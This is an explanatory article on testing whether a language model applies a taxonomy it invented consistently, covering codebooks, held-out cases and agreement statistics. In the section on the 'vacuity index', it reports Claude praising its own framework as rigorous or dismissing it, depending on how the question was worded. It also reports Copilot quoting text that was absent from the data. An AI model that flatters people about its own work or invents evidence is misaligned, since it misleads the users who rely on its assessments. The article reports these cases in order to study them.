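# Testing whether a language model can consistently apply a framework it has invented

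## What an invented framework is and what the test can show

A large language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text after training on a vast amount of it. When people ask one to analyse a subject, it often produces a framework, or taxonomy, which is a set of named and defined categories for sorting cases of that subject. Sometimes the model takes the categories from an established source, such as a diagnostic manual. If it makes them up in response to the request, the framework is an invented one.

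Inventing a framework is a normal part of research, but a list of names and definitions looks much the same whether or not any analysis lies behind it. One way to learn more is to have the model classify a set of cases with its own categories, then classify them again with no memory of the first attempt, and to have other models and people do the same. If the labels keep changing, the categories are not sorting the cases.

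An imaginary company that sells a subscription shows a model a batch of old cancellation messages and asks why customers cancel. The model proposes five categories: price (the service costs too much), declining value (the customer gets less out of it than before), friction (using or managing it is too much trouble), life change (the customer's circumstances have changed) and loss of trust (the customer no longer believes that the company deals fairly). The company has 200 more messages to test them on. In one, a customer writes that she hardly opens the app these days and can't justify the new monthly fee. Her message fits the definitions of both price and declining value. If the model answers "price" on Monday and "declining value" on Tuesday, the company's chart of cancellations by cause will depend partly on when the model classified the messages.

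### Why models produce frameworks so readily

Training explains part of it. Developers train a language model on human preferences as well as on text. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model (a reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested what this kind of scoring favours. They rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as list formatting or jargon, and kept the rest as constant as they could. The preference models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, human annotators also favoured structure, picking the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure.

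Readers like lists, and the models have learned this preference. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases on lists, but in more than half of cases on jargon and on answers that make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. These experiments covered bullet points but not taxonomies, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same pressure produces five crisp categories where two tentative reasons would fit the evidence better.

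research musings' *Coherent, plausible, and wrong* describes a case of this. The newsletter's team works in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and the author of the post was preparing something for April Fool's Day: an index of how vacuous a research article is. Claude had titles, abstracts, authors, affiliations and fields of research to work with. It proposed six components, among them an "Abstract Fog Score" for buzzword density and a "Hype-Field Discount" that penalised papers on AI, nanomedicine and blockchain. It combined them in a weighted sum and added a table of validation checks. The author then remarked that the text of titles and abstracts might be hard to extract. Claude's revised plan did without both, and it had seven components. It came with the reassurance that metadata are "harder to game".

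All seven may have had a use. But the framework grew as the evidence for it shrank, and the author then asked Claude about it in three fresh sessions. When asked neutrally for an evaluation, Claude praised "a genuinely interesting framework". When the author mentioned a colleague's scorn and a plan to publish, Claude called the formula and the validation table "actually quite rigorous". When the author asked bluntly whether the framework was bullshit, Claude said it was, and called it an arbitrary composite of weakly related signals. A different Claude model, given the neutral wording, mixed praise with criticism. In one more session, the author had Claude first consider whether "vacuity" was the right thing to measure, and Claude answered that the word lumped several problems together.

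This is one person's account, with one session for each wording. It is still reason enough not to rely on asking the model whether its framework is any good, because the model's verdict changed with the wording of the question. Nobody in the account scored an article with either version of the index, so we can't tell whether having six components or seven would affect the results.

### Why good names and definitions prove little

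A name can make an explanation more satisfying to people too. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, gave 160 adults short stories about odd behaviour. In one, a man takes a valuable painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Some participants read that he had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read the same explanation with an invented name for the tendency, "Depathapy". The name added no information, but the explanation with it averaged 4.40 on a seven-point satisfaction scale, compared with 3.40 for the one without it.

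Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the experiment with 314 people in Russia and found a smaller gap, 4.97 against 4.32. The reason for the effect is less settled. Participants in the original study were more willing to believe that the behaviour had a common cause when it had a name, but those in the replication were not. Aslanov and colleagues suspect that people take a name as a sign of illness, then fill in the rest from what they know about illnesses. Whatever the reason, a heading such as "loss of trust" may well have a similar effect on a reader of the company's five categories, because it sounds like a diagnosis.

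A model's definitions are only slightly better evidence of a working framework than the names it invents. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but still often failed to use the concepts they had just defined. The results of applying a generated taxonomy are better evidence.

In *TnT-LLM*, Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024) built an early system for doing this. They wanted to know what people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for. A model first wrote a short summary of each conversation in a sample. It drafted a taxonomy from a batch of 200 summaries, then checked the draft against each further batch, listed the problems and revised it. In a final step, it reviewed the whole taxonomy. The researchers asked for ten categories of user intent and 25 subject areas, and lightly edited the results for clarity. GPT-4 then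 used these categories to label conversations, and four of the researchers labelled 400 by hand.

Agreement was measured on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. On the main intent of a conversation, the people agreed with one another at 0.55, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority at 0.57. For subject areas, the figures were 0.62 and 0.70. The intent list was harder to apply even though it was shorter, presumably because identifying what somebody wants takes more inference than identifying the subject. When labellers could give every label that applied, GPT-4's agreement with the people fell to 0.27 for intent and 0.10 for subject, because it assigned many more labels than they did. The system also offered an "Other" label, and in an earlier check fewer than 0.5% of conversations received it. That low rate is weak evidence that the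 categories fit well, because a broad enough category will take anything.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, ran the TnT-LLM procedure with five newer models on software engineering material, such as bug reports and build logs, for which human researchers had already published taxonomies. Three models scored the generated and human taxonomies on twelve criteria, and the averages differed by only 0.018 on a five-point scale. The results were more modest when three models independently used the taxonomies to label the material. They agreed at between 0.57 and 0.65 with the generated taxonomies, depending on which model had written the taxonomy, and at 0.585 with the human ones.

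Scores for precise terms and for plain language barely predicted agreement (correlations of 0.18 and 0.15, neither distinguishable from zero). Scores for lack of overlap between categories predicted it somewhat better, at 0.31. It therefore helps readers of a new framework to look for two categories that could both cover the same case, as price and declining value can, but that is a poor substitute for trying the framework out.

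Newer systems still generate categories first and then label with them. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used TnT-LLM's method of generating categories to sort about 7,000 mistakes by 83 language models into 17 types. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), the classifying model receives each category's name and description but none of the example texts behind them, so it has to rely on the wording alone. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) similarly treats a generated category as useful only if it is recognisable beyond the model that produced it.

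### Reliability, validity and origin

Agreement figures like these answer one question about a framework, and it is easy to read them as answers to two others.

Reliability is whether the labels repeat: whether the customer with the unused app would get the same label in a second run (a fresh session with no memory of earlier labelling), from another model, or from an employee. To test this fairly, the framework has to be written out as a codebook, with definitions, rules for what is in and out, and examples. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models write codebooks from interview transcripts. For every category, the prompt required a label, a definition of one or two sentences, a statement of what it covers, a near miss that it does not cover, and a short example, all precise enough for a second coder to apply without the author present. For "price",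 the near miss might be a customer who would gladly pay the fee if she still used the app, which would settle how to label the message that the definitions alone left open.

Validity here is whether the categories capture customers' actual reasons for leaving. A rule that sorts messages by whether they have an odd or even number of words would give the same labels every time but explain no cancellations. The model's five categories have no place for customers who left for a competitor. The model might file all of them under price in every run, giving the company a stable figure that hid one of its main problems. Tamme and colleagues write that a model can apply a system consistently while the system suppresses distinctions that another model would have kept. Repeated runs do not help with this, because they share the same training and can share the same mistakes.

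Origin is whether the framework came from the material. The model in the example had the company's messages, but its training will also have included many articles on why customers cancel, and it might have produced the same five categories from blank messages. Researchers who took part in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) had the same worry about themes that models generate. In their prompt, Tamme and colleagues sensibly tell the model to stay strictly within the sample and not to create speculative categories, but the instruction doesn't prove that the model complied.

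Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, found some basis for the worry. In September 2024 they gave Microsoft's Copilot five published datasets and asked for themes with supporting quotations. On average, 58% of the quotations appeared nowhere in the data. Copilot also drew most of its themes from the first two or three pages, though some datasets ran past 150. It was much weaker than current systems, and bad quotations don't rule out sensible themes. For one dataset, three of Copilot's five themes matched those of the human researchers. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), a reply to the Copilot study, reports a new analysis of one of the datasets in which a language model recovered several of the human themes, at least judging by their labels.

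A framework that came from elsewhere may still serve the company well, since stock categories become common because they are useful. But the claim that it emerged from these messages would be false. A confabulation is a fluent account that a model presents as analysis or explanation but did not derive from the material it is supposed to describe.

The consistency test measures reliability directly. It gives only indirect evidence about validity, and mostly evidence against it. The company learns little about a message from a label that changes from run to run, but even a stable label may be wrong. The test is weaker evidence still about a framework's origin, because a model could apply half-remembered stock categories very consistently. Middling agreement can't by itself show that a framework is made up either, since the taxonomies that researchers built by hand from the material in the study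 by Nakashima and colleagues got about the same agreement as the generated ones.

The tester first writes the framework down as a codebook and chooses the cases. The model labels them several times in fresh runs, and the tester measures how well the labels agree. Other models and people then apply the same codebook. Next, the tester changes or removes the category names to see whether the definitions affect the labels. The model then writes examples of each category and judges them. After that, the tester asks the model to produce the framework again from scratch, and also to produce one from material that has no structure to find. Finally, it is worth checking the categories against outside facts, such as which customers come back when the company offers a discount, and asking where the categories came from.

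## Fixing the framework and choosing the cases

A model often delivers a framework as little more than a list of names. In *ASTAGEN*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the notes that programmers leave about shortcuts in their own code. The model's categories were names of one to three words, with no rules for applying them. A name alone doesn't settle which cases belong in a category. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) describes two established projects that record protests, only one of which counts rallies in support of somebody as protests. A model that receives only the word "protest" has to rely on what the word usually meant in its training data.

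### From a name to a rule

Every category needs the five parts that Tamme and colleagues required, from label to example, and a category that forms a scale also needs an ordered list of its levels. The levels of friction, for example, might be minor annoyance, repeated trouble and inability to use the service. The tester should decide which categories are scales, because models differ widely in how many they mark as scales. Given the same interviews about employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 of its 16 categories as scales, and DeepSeek v4-pro marked none of its 27.

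Here is the price category from the subscription example, before and after this work:

| Part | The model's version | The codebook's version |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Price | Price |
| Definition | The service costs too much | The customer still wants the service but is leaving because of what it costs |
| Include | (none) | A price rise, the end of a discount, a cheaper competitor |
| Exclude | (none) | A customer who objects to the fee because she has stopped using the service (declining value); one who can't afford it after losing a job (life change); one who found a charge she had not agreed to (loss of trust) |
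| Example | (none) | "I use it every day, but £15 a month is more than I'll pay for an app." |
| Levels | (none) | None: the label applies or it doesn't |

The customer with the unused app now belongs under declining value. Someone else might have set the boundary elsewhere, but two people can now apply it the same way.

Each exclusion names another category for the excluded case, and that category's definition is worth checking to make sure it covers the case. Halterman and Keith print part of a codebook for political violence in Pakistan that excludes clashes with the police from "riot". Its example is a mob that beat officers who had raided a gambling den, which is supposed to count as a "violent political demonstration" instead. But that category's definition requires a crowd responding to a political event, and a gambling raid hardly seems to be one. Political scientists wrote this codebook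 and used it to code tens of thousands of reports, and a model's first draft probably has worse gaps.

Setting out the rules in separate parts seems to help. Halterman and Keith rewrote three existing codebooks this way and had two small models apply the old and new versions. They compared the results with human labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. On the protest codebook, one model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.61 and the other's from 0.51 to 0.65. On a codebook with 142 categories of statements in party manifestos, the rewriting made little difference, and both scores stayed near 0.2. Both models were far weaker than current ones, so current models may not improve by the same amount.

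The coder should also get all the categories at once. A model given only the definition of "assassination" might reasonably apply it to a drone strike, even though the codebook has a separate category for drone strikes.

### Leftovers and ties

Some messages will fit none of the five categories. Tamme and colleagues added one residual category to every codebook, for content that is relevant but fits no other code, and told the models not to create their own catch-all categories. In the subscription example, the residual category would hold the message from the customer who left for a competitor with better features.

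A message that says only "please cancel" gives no reason, so it needs its own label, such as "no reason given". Tamme and colleagues let models leave a passage blank when nothing applied, so a blank could mean either that the model had rejected every label or that it had skipped the passage.

Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab*, make a similar distinction. They had GPT build a taxonomy of 3,185 personal goals described by people in Colombia, such as losing weight or buying a house. Goals that made sense but fitted no category were "orphans", and nonsense was "not applicable". They suggest that a taxonomy covers its subject well enough if fewer than 5% of cases are orphans, and they found none in their test of 150 goals. However, their definition of "not applicable" also included responses that "do not fit into any relevant category",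 so an orphan could have gone there unnoticed.

The tester also has to choose between one label per case and several. With one label, the categories' shares add up to 100% and agreement figures are easy to read. Several labels lose less information, since a customer can have two reasons for leaving, but coders then also differ in how freely they assign labels, as GPT-4 and the human labellers did with the Copilot conversations. Carmona-Díaz and colleagues found a workable compromise in which a goal scores 2 in its main category and 1 in any category that serves as a step towards it. For example, "Saving to buy a house" scores 2 for material acquisition and 1 for financial stability.

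This still leaves ties. If a customer writes that the app keeps crashing and the price has gone up, friction and price fit equally well. When two ends are equal, Carmona-Díaz and colleagues give the main score to the one the person mentions first. The rule is arbitrary, but that matters much less than having it in writing. Without it, one coder will choose the complaint that comes first and another the one that sounds angriest, and their disagreement will look like confusion about the categories. If the rule is to try the categories in a fixed order and stop at the first that fits, the codebook should give the order, since it can change the share the company reports for each category.

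Ties between coders also need a rule. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, three models labelled each post, and GPT-4o's label was used whenever all three differed. This rule gives every post a label, but anyone testing consistency has to keep the three original labels and measure agreement between them.

### What makes a taxonomy usable

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, require a taxonomy to give every case exactly one of the listed characteristics along each dimension, such as the reason for leaving. The characteristics in a dimension therefore can't overlap and must together cover every case. A useful taxonomy, in their view, is also concise, has enough categories to tell cases apart, covers the known cases, leaves room for new categories and explains something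 about the cases. They admit that the first two criteria conflict, and they aim for a useful taxonomy because they don't think anyone can identify the correct one.

*Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (Zou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar list into four scores and applied them to four published taxonomies, using 487 mistakes by learners of English.

- Coverage is the share of cases that receive a named category and not "other". It ranged from 16% to 98%.
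- Exclusivity falls when a model is confident of more than one label for the same case.
- Balance measures how evenly the cases spread over the categories. With $m$ categories and a share $p_i$ of cases in each, it is $-\sum p_i \log p_i / \log m$, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 if one category takes everything.
- Usability combines how accurately models apply the taxonomy with how well people agree when they use it.

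Coverage is simple and worth reporting. Exclusivity is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on which model supplies the confidence. One taxonomy from 1974 scored 0.77 with one model and 0.10 with another. Balance deserves the least weight. If 80% of the company's customers leave over price and the rest divide evenly among the other four categories, the framework scores only 0.48, even though that imbalance is useful for the company to know. A low balance score is only a reason to check whether one category is too broad.

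A careful reader can often find overlapping categories without any scores. The first taxonomy GPT gave Carmona-Díaz and colleagues had separate categories for learning languages and education, and a goal of learning English appeared as an example under both. The researchers merged the two categories.

A public database run by the European Commission has the same problem on a much larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report every content moderation decision and assign it one of 17 categories, which Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) examined in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. Fourteen categories name a kind of harmful or illegal content. Another is a catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms and conditions, with sub-categories that include nudity, age-specific restrictions and goods that the platform does not permit. Other categories, such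 as protection of minors and unsafe or prohibited products, already cover much of this. A platform that removes a listing for a banned product can truthfully report it as either a prohibited product or a violation of its terms, and the schema has no rule for choosing between them.

Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 match the categories to passages in 447 policy documents from 31 services, allowing several categories per passage. GPT-4.1 assigned the catch-all more than any other category, in 21.4% of assignments, often alongside a specific one. These assignments are much weaker evidence than the list of categories itself, because when one of the researchers labelled a sample of 75 passages by hand, she agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels.

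The company would create the same problem if it added a category called "dissatisfied with the service", because a customer who complains about price is also dissatisfied. A residual category needs a rule that coders use it only when no named category applies.

### Why the framework has to stay still

People change their standards as they apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners who build software on language models graded a model's answers and developed criteria for judging them. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets. Five practitioners wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most were. The researchers call this criteria drift and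 doubt that more time would have ended it, since the criteria depended on the answers people happened to see.

Drift in the criteria is useful while somebody is writing a codebook. One participant said of the criteria, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." During a test, however, drift invalidates the result. If the tester narrows the definition of "price" after the first hundred messages, the labels for the first and second hundred come from different codebooks, and a disagreement between runs may reflect the edit rather than the model's inconsistency.

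So the tester should revise the codebook on one set of cases, freeze it, then test on another. The company can use the old batch, which the model saw when it invented the categories, for revision. Nickerson and colleagues' stopping conditions work well as a rule for when to freeze: the last pass through a representative sample added, merged or split no categories, and every category has at least one case. Some categories may be dropped before then. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when users push them, a model drafted a codebook of 34 categories, several of which later failed a reliability check.

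Each frozen version needs a number, a date and a note of what changed and which case prompted the change. *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives* (Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) includes a log of this kind. The researchers were looking for passages about friendships formed through the arts in interviews about people's experience of arts programmes. Over three rounds on ten passages, two researchers compared their labels with a model's and adjusted the definition. In one round, the model flagged a friendship between a student and a school janitor who shared an interest in poetry. Both researchers had missed it, and they widened the definition to include it. The record should also give the exact model, its settings, the full prompt, the number of cases in each request and the order of the categories, which can affect the labels.

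Any change after the freeze makes a new version, and all the cases need labelling again. Old and new labels shouldn't be combined in the same agreement figure. Extra rules may not improve agreement much. Carmona-Díaz and colleagues wrote nine classification rules after their first test and tried them on a different set of goals. Agreement went from 0.824 to 0.827.

### Which cases to use

Jiang and colleagues also show why the test needs held-out cases, which are cases not used to invent or revise the framework. By the third round, the model and both researchers agreed on all ten practice passages, as expected, since those passages had shaped the definition. On 100 new passages, the model found 88% of those the researchers had marked, but between a fifth and a quarter of the passages it marked were ones they had not.

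The test must also exclude messages that appear in the codebook as examples, since the coder has already seen the answers. *Conduct Under Pressure* tested its codebook on 198 transcripts that had supplied none of its examples.

Next, the tester divides the text into units and keeps the same division for every run. A long message might complain about a price rise, then a crash, then a rude reply from support. If it counts as one case in one run and three in another, the labels will differ even if the model interprets every sentence the same way both times. Tamme and colleagues kept interview answers of up to 80 words whole, split longer ones at the ends of sentences, and gave every model the same 13,166 numbered pieces. They left out the interviewer's questions, which may have made some answers hard to interpret. For the company, the simplest choice is to treat each message as one case.

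Most of the cases should come from a random draw, because only a random draw can show how well the framework works on ordinary messages. But a random draw may contain few hard cases, so it helps to add a second set of hard ones. Some of these should be boundary cases that could fit two categories, like the customer with the unused app. *Me and My Bot* checked extra posts on which its three models had disagreed, then used the errors to revise the codebook. Agreement on this second set is a poor guide to agreement in general, so the tester should report it separately.

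The second set also needs cases that fit no category, such as a request for an invoice that reached the cancellation inbox by mistake. Models can assign categories too readily, and a test made up entirely of cases that fit would not reveal this. In the sample of 75 passages from the platforms' policies, GPT-4.1 assigned at least one category to 60, but the human annotator found that 23 of those 60 fitted none.

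### How many cases

Suppose that two runs give the same label to 80% of the messages. With another random sample the figure would have come out slightly different, and the usual 95% margin for a share $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 50 messages, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. For 200 messages it is about 5.5 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Running the model more often over the same messages doesn't shrink the margin, because the uncertainty comes from which messages are in the sample. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so it doesn't hold if several messages come from the same customer.

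The company might prefer to use 100 of its 200 messages now and save the rest for a second version of the codebook. The margin would then be about 8 points, which is probably acceptable if the first version is likely to need changes.

Rare categories are a bigger problem. If life change accounts for 5% of cancellations, a sample of 200 messages will contain about 10 such cases on average, but could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. Agreement of 80% on 10 cases has a margin of error of about 25 points, and the formula is only a rough guide with so few cases. A random sample would need about 1,000 messages to supply 50 such cases. The tester can instead search a larger set of messages for likely examples and report them separately, but searching by the model's own labels will find only cases the model already recognises.

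Carmona-Díaz and colleagues recommend at least ten cases per category, though they admit the number is arbitrary. Ten cases are enough to reveal a category that fails outright, but too few to reliably distinguish one that works 90% of the time from one that works 70% of the time.

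## Repeating the classification and measuring agreement

For the basic test, the company gives the model the whole frozen codebook and one of the 200 held-out messages, and the model returns a label. The company does this for all 200 messages, then repeats the full run at least twice. Each request starts a new session with any memory feature switched off, because a model that can see its earlier label may copy it.

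The prompt, the settings and the other recorded details stay the same between runs. Sending one message per request costs more than sending fifty together, but it stops the model from judging a message against the others in the batch. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, used one request per answer when they had models code students' survey answers. Each request also included the survey question and the full codebook. The model had to return codes from the list, a one-sentence reason that cited the student's wording, and a flag if it was unsure. The reasons are useful when two runs disagree, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced the label.

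Three runs are enough to estimate overall agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried up to ten runs of the same judging task and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on the agreement score. But three runs are too few to show whether the model labels a single message consistently. If it labels a message "price" 70% of the time and "declining value" the rest of the time, three runs will all agree 37% of the time by chance, compared with about 3% for ten runs. It therefore makes sense to run the boundary cases more often than the rest.

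### Why temperature zero can mislead

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It gives every possible next piece a probability, then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable piece, so repeated runs should give the same answer, although small variations in how the provider's computers process the request can still change it.

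Suppose a message fits the definitions of both "price" and "declining value", and the model gives them probabilities of 51% and 49%. At temperature zero, it will answer "price" in every run. If it picks according to the probabilities, two runs will agree only about half the time. The definitions are equally unclear in both cases, but temperature zero hides this because the model always picks the slightly more probable category. A small change to the prompt could move this message, and others like it, into the other category.

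It's therefore better to test at the model's normal settings. Often there is no choice, because current frontier models reject or discourage other values, which is why Geng and colleagues kept the providers' defaults. If the company plans to use temperature zero for its real labelling, it can also test at that setting, but perfect agreement there will show only that somebody could reproduce the chart.

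### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages that get the same label in two runs, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Two runs that pick at random between two labels will agree half the time, and with five labels they will agree a fifth of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement.

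Suppose that the model answers one yes-or-no question about 100 messages: is this customer leaving over price?

| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Run 1: no | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The runs agree on 40 + 30 = 70 messages, so observed agreement, $A_o$, is 0.70. To find the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, imagine that each run still answers "yes" 55 times but ignores what the messages say. Both would answer "yes" for 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the messages and "no" for 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which makes 0.505 in all. The most that two runs could gain over chance is 1 − 0.505 = 0.495, and these two gained 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. Kappa is the second figure divided by the first:

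$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.195}{0.495} \approx 0.39$$

The runs therefore achieved about two-fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance. The same method works for more than two labels, with one term in $A_e$ for each label.

### When one answer is rare

Now suppose the question is whether a message gives any reason for leaving, and nearly all of them do. Each run labels five messages "no", but it is a different set of five each time.

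| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Run 1: no | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Agreement is now 90% instead of 70%, but that is very slightly worse than chance. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) uses the same proportions to explain why percentage agreement can't be trusted when one category is much more common than the others.

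Kappa should be low here, because the only hard part of the task was finding the few messages with no reason, and the two runs never found the same one. But kappa is also very unstable in this situation. Each "no" message the runs shared would have raised it by about 0.21. It would have been 0.16 if they had agreed on one of their five "no" messages, and 0.58 if they had agreed on three.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group. Only 5.7% of posts did, so a random sample of 100 would have held about six. To get enough positives to calculate kappa, they had a second model label 50 posts that their main model had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. Kappa was 0.37, but that figure doesn't describe agreement on a random sample of posts.

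They also compared labels for the type of claim on the 19 posts that both models had flagged. The models agreed about "governance" on 17 posts and about "status" on 16, but kappa was 0.73 for governance and only 0.31 for status. For a third type, they agreed on all 19 posts, but kappa was undefined. Both models had given the same answer for every post, so the expected chance agreement was 100% and the formula divides by zero.

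Geng and colleagues sensibly report each code's frequency and raw agreement, but give kappa only for codes that apply to at least 5% of answers. Even among those codes, the five with the lowest kappas were uncommon (5% to 8% of answers), and raw agreement on each was at least 93%.

Other formulas penalize rare categories less because they define chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, PABAK always sets it at 0.5, while Gwet's AC1 uses $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "yes" answers. For the second table, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, compared with −0.05 for kappa. These high scores are weak evidence of consistency, because two runs that ignored the messages and answered "yes" 95% of the time would average about 0.81 and 0.90. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main measure in advance and reporting another beside it, so that nobody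 can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

A low kappa can also accurately reflect weak agreement. *Me and My Bot*, the study of Reddit posts about AI companions, had three models decide whether each post was about the poster's own relationship with a bot. All three agreed on 59.8% of posts, and the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.49. The final answers to this question split 45% to 55%, so its kappa can't be explained by one category dominating the others, which is the reason *Me and My Bot* gives for its moderate kappas. With two labels and an even split, three models guessing at random would all agree a quarter of the time, so 59.8% is not very high. For the main topic of a post, which had six categories, the models all agreed less often, on 49.3% of posts, but kappa was higher, at 0.60.

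### More than two runs and more than one label

Kappa compares two sets of labels. For three or more runs, the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between pairs of labels on the same message. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from all the labels the runs produced. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

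Suppose three runs answer the price question for 100 messages. They all agree on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. In a split, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so $D_o$ is 30 × (2/3) / 100 = 0.20. If half of the 300 answers are "yes", two answers drawn at random differ with probability 0.502. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.502, or 0.60. "All three runs agreed on 70%" and "pairs of runs agreed 80% of the time" both describe this result, so a report should specify which figure it gives.

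Alpha also suits repeated runs because it estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all runs, and runs of one model are interchangeable. Kappa estimates it from how often each coder uses each label, which makes sense for two people, since one may use "price" more often than the other. In practice the choice makes little difference. Alpha is 0.40 for the first table above and −0.05 for the second.

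If a message can have several labels, the tester has to decide how to measure the difference between two sets of labels. Requiring an exact match is harsh. In the study by Geng and colleagues, three models gave identical sets of codes for 82% of answers to a question that averaged 1.2 codes per answer, but for only 38% of answers to one that averaged 2.6. Much of that gap came from disagreements over single, marginal codes. The average overlap between two models' sets was 0.92 on the first question and still 0.76 on the second.

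Alpha can give partial credit if the tester supplies a measure of distance. A common one is MASI, from Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. It multiplies two numbers and subtracts the result from 1:

$$d = 1 - J \times M$$

$J$, the Jaccard index, is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. $M$ is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

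If one run labels a message "price" and "friction" and the next labels it only "price", the sets share one label out of two, so $J$ is 1/2. One set contains the other, so $M$ is 2/3. The distance is $1 - JM = 1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. The table compares this distance with two simpler measures, Jaccard distance ($1 - J$) and Hamming distance (the share of the five categories on which the runs differ).

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming |
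|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, friction | Price, friction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Price, friction | Price | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Price, friction | Price, declining value | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2/5 |
| Price | Friction | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

Hamming distance is the same for the last two rows, although the runs share a label in one and no labels in the other. It also counts every category that both runs leave out as an agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which it is, but they all agree that it isn't a horse, so adding more animals to the list raises raw agreement without making anyone more reliable. MASI doesn't count these shared omissions, but it is severe when one run merely adds a second label, giving a distance of 2/3. The company could reasonably use either MASI or Jaccard distance, as long as it chooses before seeing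 the results.

### Blanks, margins and single categories

Sometimes a run produces no usable label because the model refuses, invents a category or returns something the software can't read. Geng and colleagues had a program check every answer against the list of codes. If an answer failed, the model got one more try with the error message attached, and the researchers logged any second failure. One answer out of 756 ended up without valid codes from all three models. Retrying after a formatting error is fine, but retrying because a label looks wrong would spoil the test.

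Blanks matter most when they fall on hard cases. If a run skips 10 of 100 messages and matches the previous run on 72 of the other 90, agreement is 80% without the blanks and 72% if they count as disagreements. The company should report both. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter, describes missing ratings as an important problem that is often overlooked in the literature. Alpha can still be calculated when ratings are missing, since a message with two labels out of three still supplies one pair, but it doesn't show whether the missing labels would have agreed.

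Deliberate exclusions can have the same effect. In *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024), two coders could give each metaphor several intentions or set it aside. One or both of them set aside 59 of the 360 metaphors, and alpha, calculated with MASI distance on the remaining 301, was 0.77. That figure leaves out every disagreement in which one coder set a metaphor aside and the other labelled it. A codebook with explicit "other" and "no reason given" labels avoids this, because those choices are included in the calculation.

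Kappa and alpha also need margins of error. For the first table, the usual margin on 70% agreement among 100 messages is 9 percentage points. Dividing 0.09 by the maximum possible gain over chance agreement, 0.495, gives a rough margin of 0.18 for kappa, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.58.

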